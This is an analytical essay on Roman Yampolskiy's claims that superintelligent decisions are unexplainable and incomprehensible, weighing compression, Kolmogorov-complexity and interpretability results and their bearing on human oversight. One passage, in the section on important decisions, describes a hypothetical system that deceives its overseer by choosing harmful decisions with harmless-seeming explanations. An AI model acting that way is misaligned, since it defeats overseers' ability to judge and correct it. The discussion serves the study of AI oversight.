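# Unexplainability and incomprehensibility arguments about superintelligent decisions

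## The argument and its four premises

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are two claimed limits on how well people can understand advanced artificial intelligence. The fullest statement of both is Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes mainly about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. He argues that anyone who asks such a system to explain certain decisions will get either a simplification that loses accuracy or a full account that no human can follow. People would then fail to understand decisions they are supposed to oversee. Oversight here means the ability to judge a system's decisions and to approve, correct or stop them.

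The argument starts from the fact that a modern neural network contains millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training process sets automatically. Many early AI systems instead ran on rules that human experts supplied and that developers and users could read. Organisations use neural networks in banking, hiring, admissions and security, where the law often requires reasons for a decision. The field of explainable AI tries to provide these reasons. Yampolskiy complains that the field had noticed a trade-off between accurate explanations and simple ones but had not worked out its consequences.

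He later made both claims part of a larger case about control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asked how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concluded that complete control is impossible. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the two definitions in a list of fifteen obstacles, along with unpredictability, unprovability (no one can prove a system safe) and unverifiability (no one can fully check a system for errors). The same material fills one chapter of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he described these results as a toolbox and allowed that a critic could dismiss any one of them as unimportant so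 long as outcomes are good. The case against control therefore does not depend on the argument about explanation.

### The two definitions

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions made by an intelligent system" when the explanation must be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human "completely understanding any 100%-accurate explanation" of certain decisions. He presents these as complementary results about what a system can explain and what a person can understand.

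For any given decision, however, the two definitions come to the same thing if "comprehensible" means "completely understood by some human". Take one decision and collect every fully accurate explanation of it. The decision is unexplainable if no explanation in the collection is comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if every explanation in the collection is beyond the complete understanding of every human. In symbols, let A(d) be the set of fully accurate explanations of a decision d, and let C(e) mean that some human can completely understand the explanation e:

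- d is unexplainable: ¬∃e ∈ A(d) such that C(e) (there is no accurate explanation that some human can understand)
- d is incomprehensible: ∀e ∈ A(d), ¬C(e) (every accurate explanation is one that no human can understand)

The two lines are logically equivalent, even if A(d) is empty, since both are then trivially true. So if even one person completely understands one accurate explanation of a decision, both claims are false for that decision.

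The definitions describe different things only if the words change their meaning. According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, advanced systems could not accurately explain some decisions, and people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. This suggests that unexplainability means failing to produce any accurate explanation, which is a stronger claim than the definition makes. Alternatively, "comprehensible" could mean "partly understood". An unexplainable decision would then have no accurate explanation that anyone could even partly understand. It would be incomprehensible too, but an incomprehensible decision might still have an accurate explanation that people could follow in part.

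Yampolskiy supports unexplainability and incomprehensibility with different arguments. He describes both as problems of communication between a sender, the AI, and a receiver, the person. His argument for unexplainability concerns the sender, which must compress a decision with a vast number of contributing factors into something shorter. His argument for incomprehensibility concerns the receiver, whose memory and intelligence are limited. Both arguments support the same conclusion, so they are not two separate discoveries about the same decision.

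Neither route is an accepted proof. Yampolskiy's own survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), marks unexplainability as not proven. It also marks the 2019 paper's argument for incomprehensibility as not proven, though it credits a different author with a proof under a special definition of comprehension. The survey adds that the 2019 definitions don't state what an explanation's accuracy should be measured against.

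### Unpredictability and ordinary opacity

Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as a related but different limit. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines it as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

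This proof does not apply to explanation. Unlike a prediction, an explanation comes after the decision, and a person may well understand a decision that they could never have reached alone. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win but not which moves it would choose, yet a strong player might understand the reasons for many of those moves afterwards. Conversely, a bank clerk may learn to predict which applicants a scoring system will reject without knowing how it calculates the scores.

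Both claims also differ from the ordinary "black box" opacity of neural networks. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining it. Humphreys also describes an "essential" opacity, where the agent cannot come to know those elements. Zednik notes that this limit is practical and depends on resources such as time, money and computing power, so better techniques of analysis may reduce the opacity.

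The problem remains even with access to the network's contents. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that a neural network is fully transparent mathematically, but people generally cannot read its mathematical expression as a statement about what the network models. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates opacity in practice, where a system is too large for anyone to inspect in full, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer can understand it. On that account, virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, at least in core aspects of their training and functioning.

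Yampolskiy's claim is broader than any of this, because it covers every possible explanation, including those that future techniques might produce, and extends to superintelligent systems that are not neural networks. It is narrower in another respect, because it concerns certain decisions and not the system as a whole. People may have accurate explanations of many of a network's individual outputs even when the network is a black box in the ordinary sense. The opacity of current networks therefore makes the claim somewhat more plausible but does not establish it.

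### The four premises

Yampolskiy does not number the steps of his argument. It rests on four premises:

1. For some decisions of a superintelligent system, no one can make a complete account short.
2. A shortened account of such a decision is inaccurate.
3. The complete account exceeds every human mind.
4. People cannot oversee what they do not understand.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligent system will make some decisions that people cannot oversee. Premises 2 and 3 are enough to give the two definitions: only complete accounts are fully accurate, and no human can understand those. Premise 1 supports premise 3 by ruling out a clever restatement that would let people understand the complete account.

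Yampolskiy supports premise 1 with an argument from data compression and premise 2 with the example of a system that uses a hundred inputs to make a loan decision but cites only one or two to explain it. A system could avoid simplifying by reporting everything, but in his view an exact report of a neural network's decision would just be a copy of the network. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls the same choice in today's methods the "deep-superficial paradox". Deep explanations are faithful to the system but most users cannot understand them, while superficial explanations are easy to understand but incomplete or even fabricated. The parallel is only partial, because a specialist may understand an explanation that most users cannot, whereas under premise 3 no one can understand the complete account.

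Length alone does not establish premise 3, because a person may be able to work through a very long account given enough years, and a short one may be too difficult for anybody. Yampolskiy therefore adds arguments about human intelligence, based on IQ scores, and about mathematical proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. When his interviewer at the Future of Life Institute asked whether the problem was time, he answered that it was overall complexity, because a person with a short-term memory of about seven items cannot follow a system that handles a million variables at once. He granted that written notes and simpler AI tools would help, but not enough to overcome this limit.

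Premise 4 links understanding to safety. Yampolskiy reasons that people need accurate explanations to find the causes of failures and prevent new ones. He adds that people who became used to accepting answers without explanation could not tell if the system began to give wrong or manipulative ones. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) raises a similar worry about institutions today, which are starting to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. It proposes that someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out and how it might still fail. Those demands are reasonable, but an official could get a sound answer to each question without a fully accurate account of the decision, so the worry supports a weaker premise than Yampolskiy needs.

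Lucas Perry, who conducted the Future of Life Institute interview, raised a different objection to premise 4. He said that parents constantly give children simplified explanations, and that good parents still look after their children's interests. Yampolskiy agreed that a person could put a wiser system in charge on similar terms, but replied that the person would have surrendered control. The exchange narrows the premise to a claim about control. Simplified explanations may be compatible with good outcomes, but Yampolskiy denies that they let people remain in charge.

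### Certain decisions and the decisions that matter

Both definitions refer to "certain decisions", so a single unexplainable decision, however trivial, would make them true. The conclusion about oversight requires a stronger claim, that the unexplainable decisions include important ones, such as whether to approve a drug or disconnect part of a power grid. The definitions don't guarantee this. The compression argument, for example, shows that some strings of data resist shortening, but not which real decisions are like those strings.

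Yampolskiy's later work suggests one way to close the gap. The controllability paper studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, on the ground that anyone who could solve that case could handle the easier ones. A hostile system of this kind might choose harmful decisions that people could not recognise as harmful. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof along these lines, assuming a system that gains by tricking its overseer. Unless the overseer has the full record of the computation, several explanations will fit the same decision, and the system can favour harmful decisions that also have a harmless explanation. The better it models the overseer, the more it can gain. This concern is serious, but it arises only if the system is already working against the people who check it. For an honest system, there is still no argument for moving from some decisions to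 the important ones.

An overseer might respond by accepting only decisions that come with an adequate explanation. Yampolskiy advises against building this restriction into a system, because the system would no longer make the best available decision, and that loss could itself affect safety. This objection treats explainable decisions as worse rather than impossible. If they are only somewhat worse, people have to weigh the loss in performance against the gain in understanding, and he does not estimate how large the loss would be.

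A theorem in Suzuki and Wang (2026), *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, illustrates the same gap. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that humans can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the AI's behaviour. The theorem concerns global explanation, which covers everything a system does. It does not rule out a good local explanation, which covers one decision or a small range of inputs. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that are important for its use, but this would help little if those were the parts that could not be explained.

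Yampolskiy concedes that a simple system in a restricted domain, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, is both explainable and comprehensible. He sees a spectrum between such programs and a superintelligence in novel, unrestricted domains. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that a simplified explanation may lose little when the explainer and the listener are nearly equal in ability, and that the unexplained share of a decision grows with the difference between them. He does not say when the loss becomes large enough to defeat oversight. The definitions do not identify that point either, because under them any loss of accuracy is a failure.

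### Causal explanation and justification

The 2019 paper uses "explanation" in two senses. A causal explanation identifies what in the system and its input produced the decision. A justification gives the reasons the decision is correct or good, regardless of what produced it. When Yampolskiy discusses what a neural network can report, he means causal explanation, and he counts the features and weights that contributed to the result. When he discusses what people can understand, he describes an ideal explanation as "a proof of correctness", which is a justification.

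His example is a superintelligent chess program that sacrifices its queen, the most powerful piece on the board. The program explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who checks this line against every possible reply will know that the sacrifice wins, but not how the program found it. The same line would justify the move even if a beginner had chosen it at random. A complete record of the program's computation would show how it chose the move, but might not help the player judge whether the move was good.

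The example also shows that people can follow the justification for some decisions made by a superhuman system. Yampolskiy argues that proofs can be arbitrarily complex, so other decisions may have no justification of manageable length. Even a queen sacrifice that brings a lasting advantage but no forced mate would be much harder to justify this way.

The same double meaning appears in the 2021 survey. Brcic and Yampolskiy say that "explanation" in the 2019 argument means proof, but in their own analysis they hold that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. Premises 1 and 2 are most plausible for causal explanation, since an account that omits a contributing factor omits part of the cause. Much of the support for premise 3 comes from results about mathematical proof, which apply to justification. Someone who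 accepts the first two premises in the causal sense and the third only as a claim about justification has no valid argument for the conclusion.

The requirements of premise 4 depend on what the overseer has to find out. Zednik argues that explanations in terms of physical parts, mathematics or reasons can all be legitimate, and that different people need different ones. A person approving the queen sacrifice needs only the justification. An examiner deciding whether a lending system discriminates unlawfully needs at least part of the causal explanation, because proof that the approved borrowers repaid their loans would not show what the system used to select them.

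## Whether a complete explanation can be short

Yampolskiy uses a compression argument to support premise 1, the claim that some decisions have no short complete account. Any decision follows from the system's code and its input, and a single whole number can encode both. A useful explanation must be shorter than this number while keeping everything relevant to the decision. He therefore treats explanation as a form of lossless compression, which stores data in less space and allows exact recovery. No method can compress every number without loss, so he concludes that nobody can explain every decision without loss.

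### The counting argument

The mathematical part of this argument is sound. Computers store data as strings of binary digits, or bits, and there are 2^n different strings of n bits. Shortening a string by ten bits or more means giving it a description of at most n − 10 bits. No two strings can share a description, because nobody could then tell which of them to restore. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1 such descriptions, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings can be shortened this much. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, for example, at most 2,047 can be. Each further bit saved halves the limit of 1 in 512, so no method can shorten more than one string in half a million by 20 bits or more.

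The counting argument applies to every possible compression method, so it gives Yampolskiy the limit he wants, one that future techniques cannot remove. But it concerns all possible strings taken together, and the data people store are far from typical. English text repeats letters, words and phrases so regularly that ordinary software shrinks it to less than half its size.

### From random strings to trained systems

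The counting argument applies to an AI system only if the strings describing its decisions resemble strings picked at random, and Yampolskiy does not argue that they do.

There is good reason to doubt that a system as a whole resembles a randomly chosen function. A network learns from examples and is useful only if it gives good answers for new inputs. A randomly chosen function's answers for a million inputs give no information about its answer for the next one. A system that performs well on new inputs must therefore rely on regularities, which make a shorter description possible.

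A separate difficulty is that the encoding includes the input, so a decision can have an incompressible encoding and a short explanation. Suppose a program decides whether a photograph is mostly dark. Every pixel contains some random noise from the camera, so nobody can compress the photograph very far without loss, and the number that encodes the program and the photograph is long. Yet one sentence fully explains the decision: the average brightness was 12 per cent, below the threshold of 30 per cent. By Yampolskiy's own standard, an explanation can leave out information that is irrelevant to the decision, which lossless compression has to keep.

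Premise 1 is more plausible for systems that store many unrelated facts. No rule predicts the telephone numbers of a million people, so a system that can recite them all needs a description about as long as the directory. A superintelligence would presumably hold a lot of information like this. The whole system would then have no short description, but a decision that used three of the telephone numbers might still have one. Premise 1 requires decisions that each depend on a huge number of independent details. Such decisions may well exist, but the counting argument does not show that they do.

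Engineers shrink trained networks by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization), deleting weights that contribute little (pruning), or training a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). These methods work because trained networks contain redundancy, which is further evidence against treating their weights as a random string. However, the smaller network's outputs usually differ slightly from the original's, so it isn't a complete account of the original.

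These reductions in size are also far smaller than a human reader would need. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading English day and night, at 238 words a minute, would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, which they regard as extremely small by the standards of 2026, still occupies 28 billion bits when each weight is stored in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Reading it would take seven years. To fit into a book of 90,000 words, the four-bit version would have to shrink by another factor of nearly ten thousand. The weights are a complete account of the network's behaviour, but nobody can read them. Asking whether a much shorter account exists requires a measure of length that does not depend on the storage format.

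### Kolmogorov complexity and perfect explanations

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but its complexity is tiny because a one-line program can print it. For nearly all strings of that length, no program is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full. The digits of pi look random but also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate as many of them as anyone wants. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Similarly, the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

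No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, and this limits what anyone can establish about premise 1. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string is simple, but a failed search does not prove that no short program exists, and no general method can prove it. Researchers could therefore show that a particular decision has a short complete explanation, but they have no comparable way to show that it lacks one.

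Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. He treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that imitates f. In his model, people can interpret g if its complexity K(g) is below some threshold. He proves two basic results:

- A perfect explanation, which agrees with f on every input, has a minimum complexity of exactly K(f).
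- An explanation whose complexity is below K(f) by more than a fixed constant gives a wrong output for at least one input.

Both follow almost directly from the definition of K(f), the length of the shortest program for f. If g agreed with f on every input, the two would be the same function, and any program for g would also be a program for f. So if g has a program shorter than K(f), it must differ from f on at least one input.

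These results do not show that K(f) is large. A network with billions of weights may compute a function that also has a short program. The results also guarantee only one error, which may be negligible. Consider a system that receives 100-bit inputs and answers yes to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and no to the rest. An exact description has to specify the exceptions, which typically takes about 91,000 bits. The explanation "it always answers no" takes a few dozen bits and is wrong for fewer than one input in 10^27. Whether that is good enough depends on the exceptions. If a yes shuts down a power grid, for example, an overseer needs to know about them.

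Rao's definition also covers only what a system does. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, so a perfect explanation in his sense need not be causal.

Rao then examines how the length of an explanation grows with the number of input variables. If a system's output changes only gradually as its input changes, one can always explain it with a table that divides each variable's range into pieces and lists one output for each combination. Ten pieces for each of three variables give 1,000 entries, but ten pieces for each of a hundred variables give 10^100. Rao adds a lower bound, which he takes to confirm that this explosive growth is unavoidable. The bound cannot hold for every such system, because one that always returns the same output has a one-line description however many variables it has. Even if it did hold, it would require the length to grow only roughly in proportion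 to the number of variables. Another theorem in the paper gives a more encouraging result, based on the data a system actually receives. If inputs with 1,000 variables all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the size of the table depends on the ten dimensions and not on the 1,000 variables.

Local explanations can be far simpler than global ones, since they have fewer cases to fit. Rao claims that their complexity grows only with the logarithm of the size of the region they cover. His proof works for a region so small that the output barely changes within it, so a single value is enough. Almost identical loan applications, for example, get almost the same score. For larger regions, he supposes that a short program can return the right value for each part, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. A single decision, the limiting case, always has a short and accurate explanation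 in his sense, because one can repeat the output. Since both of Yampolskiy's definitions concern decisions, premise 1 needs a stricter idea of completeness than Rao's.

### Random functions

Rao's most pessimistic theorem, 2.21, concerns systems with no pattern. Each input is n bits long, and a coin toss for each one decides whether the answer is yes or no. The full table of answers has N = 2^n entries, and hardly any function chosen this way has a description much shorter than N bits. Rao claims that, with near certainty, every explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong.

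A simple construction refutes Rao's minimum error. Suppose an explanation stores three quarters of the table and answers no for everything else. The stored answers are all correct and about half of the guesses are wrong, so the overall error is about one eighth. That is half of Rao's minimum, and the explanation is about a quarter shorter than the full table.

The mistake is in one step of the proof. Rao correctly calculates that a fixed explanation has a probability of at most e^(−N/8), or about 2^(−0.18N), of matching a random function on three quarters of the inputs. He then multiplies this by the number of explanations of up to k bits, at most about 2^(k+1). The product is small only when k is below about 0.18N. When k is close to N, the product is far above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability, but he treats it as negligible.

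The correct figure comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how many bits an approximate copy requires. For random yes/no answers and a permitted share of errors D, up to one half, the minimum number of bits per input is:

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

An explanation that is wrong for 1/4 of the inputs needs about 0.19 bits per input, one that is wrong for 1/8 needs about 0.46, and one that is wrong for 1/100 needs about 0.92. With 20-bit inputs, an explanation of about 198,000 bits can therefore give the right answer for three quarters of the inputs. Under Rao's theorem, doing any better would take nearly all of the table's 1,048,576 bits.

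The corrected result still gives premise 1 some support, because a nearly perfect account of a random function is almost as long as the whole table. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions on some inputs. He offers no evidence for this, so his argument has the same gap as the counting argument.

### A claimed limit on regulation

Rao also concludes, in Theorem 4.6, that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit what AI systems can do, tolerate errors in explanations, or accept that people will not understand the systems.

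The proof assumes that unrestricted capability allows unlimited Kolmogorov complexity, which will eventually exceed what any person can handle. Every interpretable explanation will then be wrong for at least one input. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap between the system's complexity and human capacity widens. But the bound he relies on is the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one, which does not depend on the size of the gap. For yes/no answers, this amounts to one mistake on some input. For outputs on a continuous scale, it is zero, because a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one. In the example with 1,000 exceptions, longer inputs and more exceptions would widen the gap while the share of wrong answers fell.

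A weaker claim still holds, namely that nobody can comply with a law that limits both the complexity and the error of explanations if no function meets both limits for a given system. Rao suspects a contradiction of this kind in Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, at least for complex models. But the article, as he presents it, requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, and an explanation can provide that without being perfect. He advises regulators to state how much error they will accept for each use, with stricter limits where the risk is higher, which is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

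### Performance, faithfulness and length

Suzuki and Wang's theorem about four incompatible conditions connects the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. In the proof, they replace interpretability with shortness, because people cannot interpret what is too long to read. An explanation is completely faithful, on their definition, if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. They apply the result to global explanations, but they derive it from an inequality about one input at a time, so it limits some local explanations as well:

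−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- x is the input and y is an output, normally the correct one.
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI produces y when it receives x. The term −log Q(y|x) is zero if the AI is certain to produce y, and it increases as y becomes less likely, so it measures poor performance.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes up at most L bits, so L|e| is its length in bits.
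- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small correction, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. It measures how complex the task is.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The inequality holds because anyone who has the explanation can calculate how likely the AI is to give each output, and can then assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. The code for y has a length of about −log Q(y|x). Together, the explanation and the code let a computer produce y from x, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. If that program has a million bits and the AI gives the correct output with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the code takes only ten bits, and the explanation has to supply nearly all of the rest.

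Now let y be a yes or a no, as in a decision about whether to approve a drug or disconnect part of a power grid. The program "print yes" is a few characters long, so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant, however difficult the decision was. The inequality therefore places no useful limit on how short an explanation can be. The statement "the system answers yes with probability 0.93" is completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense if the figure is exact. The inequality matters only when the output is long and complex, such as a computer program or a detailed plan.

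Suzuki and Wang propose a way to cover the inside of a system too: attach the values of its internal states to the output, and treat the whole list as y. Take a network that uses no randomness and answers yes after computing a billion internal numbers. It is certain to produce that list, so the performance term is zero and the inequality becomes:

L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(yes and all internal states | x) + c

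An explanation from which a computer can recover every number inside a network cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those numbers. This is close to restating what "shortest program" means. That program may be very long, but nobody knows its length, except that it is at most about as long as the network's own code and weights.

The extended inequality is also no longer tied to performance. A complex environment forces a good AI to be complex because the environment determines which ordinary outputs are correct, but it does not determine the correct values of internal states. Another network might reach the same answers by a simpler route, and its complete explanation could then be shorter. The extended inequality therefore does not show that success in a complex world requires a long causal explanation.

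The constant c also matters in practice. It depends on the program that interprets the explanation, and a program that already contains a lot of knowledge can work with shorter explanations. In the extreme case, the program contains a copy of the network and the explanation is a single character. Similarly, a doctor who hears the word "sepsis" from a colleague relies on years of training to understand it. The inequality limits how short an explanation can be only when the output is considerably more complex than the interpreter's existing knowledge.

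Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness, so they also want companies and public institutions to design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always leave something out. Counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, already work on this basis. Suzuki and Wang make an exception where a simpler substitute for the AI performs well enough. In that case, people can accept the loss of performance and may be able to explain the substitute completely.

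They acknowledge that their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. It leaves open whether an explanation that captured 99.9 per cent of a system's behaviour would be slightly shorter than a complete one or a million times shorter. They also concede that nobody can calculate how complex real environments are. They rely instead on the historical evidence that developers could not generate good text until they built very large language models, which suggests that no short program could do it.

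### Perfect chess in a page of code

Suzuki and Wang regard shortness as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Chess is an extreme example of the difference. A program for perfect chess, consisting of the rules and one procedure, fits on about a page. Given a position, the procedure lists every legal move, applies itself to each resulting position to find the opponent's best reply, and returns the move with the best guaranteed result. It stops at checkmate or a draw, and because the rules limit the length of a game, it would eventually finish. No existing computer could complete the search, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. Perfect chess is therefore simple by that measure, and Rao's theory allows an error-free one-page explanation of it.

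The page of code would not help a player understand why the best move in a difficult position is a quiet king move. All the player could learn from it is that an exhaustive search found nothing better, which is the same reason it provides for every position. It is still a complete causal explanation, because every step of the computation follows from the code and the position. To turn it into a justification, the player would have to carry out the search, which nobody can do.

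Systems that learn can have equally short descriptions. Yampolskiy remarks that some AI systems need no human knowledge to reach superhuman performance. A network that learned chess only by playing against itself is the product of a short program containing the rules, the learning procedure and the starting number for its pseudo-random choices. If the training run is exactly repeatable, anyone with enough computing power could regenerate the weights from a few pages of code. The network's decisions then have short complete accounts, even though they are as opaque as any other network's. Premise 1 is therefore false of them if "short" refers to Kolmogorov complexity.

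Yampolskiy was aware of part of this problem. He quotes José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who point out that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand. He also observes that any network could in principle be converted into a large tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. But his argument for premise 1 concerns only length. An overseer also needs to know how much work it takes to get from the account to the decision, and for the shortest program that work may be enormous. Suzuki and Wang list computing time as a gap in their own theory. They note that current models use the same weights many times, so the computation is even larger than one would expect from the number of weights.

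### Compact proofs

One line of research does count this work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers then set out to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, measuring a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. An exhaustive search therefore counts as very long even if its code is short.

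The researchers first worked out how the networks operate. A transformer uses attention to set how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In these networks, the attention a number receives increases by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its size, and the network copies the number that receives the most. The order of the four numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed practically the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

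Their proofs used different amounts of this knowledge:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its three pathways and check each exhaustively | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of how the pathways work | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

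Splitting the network into pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof another sixteen-fold lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. They also found suggestive evidence that a more faithful understanding gives a better guarantee for the same proof length.

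This trade-off is less stark than Yampolskiy's choice between a copy of the network and an inaccurate summary, because useful accounts exist in between. The shortest account is also better than the figure of 70.2 per cent suggests. The networks answer 99.92 per cent of the inputs correctly, and a reader who knows only that they copy the largest number would predict nearly all of those answers. The guarantee is lower because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. However, these are toy networks with a single layer, and the proofs concern average performance, not individual decisions. Gross and colleagues also did not show that their short proofs are the best possible, so someone may find a proof that is both short and tight.

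*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test for causal explanations of networks, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A researcher turns an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. A good explanation should give a strong guarantee with a short proof. The test could help overseers because it would penalise explanations that sound convincing but do not match the network.

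The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". After accounting for the main mechanism, they were left with small numerical remainders in which they could find no pattern. The remainders have little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for the possibility that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. This worst case can grow quickly with the number of components, until the guarantee is worthless. That is a serious problem for large models, whose workings interpretability researchers have described only in part. If the remainders are truly random, nobody will find a short exact account of them, and premise 1 is right about that part of the network. But failure to find a pattern doesn't show that none exists, and if there is one, better analysis could shorten the proofs.

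## When a simplified explanation is still true

Premise 2 is that a shortened account of a decision is inaccurate. In Yampolskiy's loan example, a lender's neural network uses a hundred features of an applicant, such as income and debt, but the explanation includes only the top one or two. He calls it inaccurate because the other features also contributed, and a system that used only the top one or two might have reached a different decision.

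He is right about the other 98 features, but a short explanation can still be accurate, depending on what the lender tells the applicant.

### A loan decision in numbers

Suppose the system adds up points for the hundred features and approves anyone who scores at least 600. One applicant scores 584, so the system refuses the loan. Three of the features work as follows:

| Feature | This applicant | Effect on the score |
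|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio (share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) | 45 per cent | Loses 2 points for each percentage point |
| Time in current job | 1 year | Gains 8 points for each year |
| Postcode | In a district with a penalty | Loses 30 points |

The applicant is 16 points short, and lowering the debt ratio by eight percentage points would add exactly 16. The lender can therefore say, "If your debt ratio had been 37 per cent and everything else had stayed the same, we would have approved the loan." This explanation is exactly true of the system, although it includes only one of 100 features. The other 99 helped determine the 37 per cent figure, but the applicant does not need a list of them because they stay the same in this comparison.

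Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind for automated decisions about people. Anyone who can run the system can check such an explanation by changing the input and running the system again, without reading its weights. A real lender's network would do more than add up points, but the same check would work however many weights it had.

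The lender could also say, "We refused you because of your debt." This is even shorter, but it can mislead. The applicant might wrongly conclude that debt was the worst part of the application, that nothing else mattered, or that any reduction in debt would have been enough. If the average applicant has a debt ratio of 40 per cent and six years in the same job, this applicant scored 10 points below the average on debt and 40 below on time in the job. Cutting the debt ratio by seven percentage points would still have left the score too low, at 598.

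Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, distinguishes incomplete models from incorrect ones. A model is incomplete if it leaves out a feature of the thing it represents, and incorrect if it represents that feature as absent. The counterfactual about debt is only incomplete. "Only your debt counted" would be incorrect, and an applicant could easily take "because of your debt" to mean that.

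Yampolskiy could reply that he means "complete" by "100% accurate". Premise 2 would then be true by definition, but it would no longer show that a short explanation misinforms people. He would still need to argue that people cannot oversee a decision when what they know about it is true but incomplete.

### Contrasts and idealizations

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A good answer picks out a difference between the two cases and ignores what they have in common. If the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, the debt ratio is one possible answer. But if the applicant asks why the lender approved a neighbour's application and not this one, and the neighbour has the same debt ratio but ten years in the same job, the answer is time in the job, because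 debt doesn't distinguish the two applications. Each answer omits nearly everything about the system, but adding the other 99 features wouldn't improve either one.

Tim Miller reviewed social science research on everyday explanation. According to Sarkar's summary, people explain why one thing happened rather than another, select a few causes from a sometimes infinite number, and adapt the explanation to what they think the listener believes. Sarkar gives the example of a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" might be true, but she wants to know why he didn't leave his brother's share alone, and "because he stole a sausage from me first" answers that. Miller also found that people select causes in a biased way, so the fact that short explanations are normal doesn't mean they are always good.

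Besides leaving things out, scientists explain by idealization, which means deliberately assuming something false. To explain why halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, physicists treat the molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules have a size and do attract one another, but at ordinary pressures this hardly affects the result. Similarly, the standard equations for the flow of water treat water as continuous, although it consists of particles.

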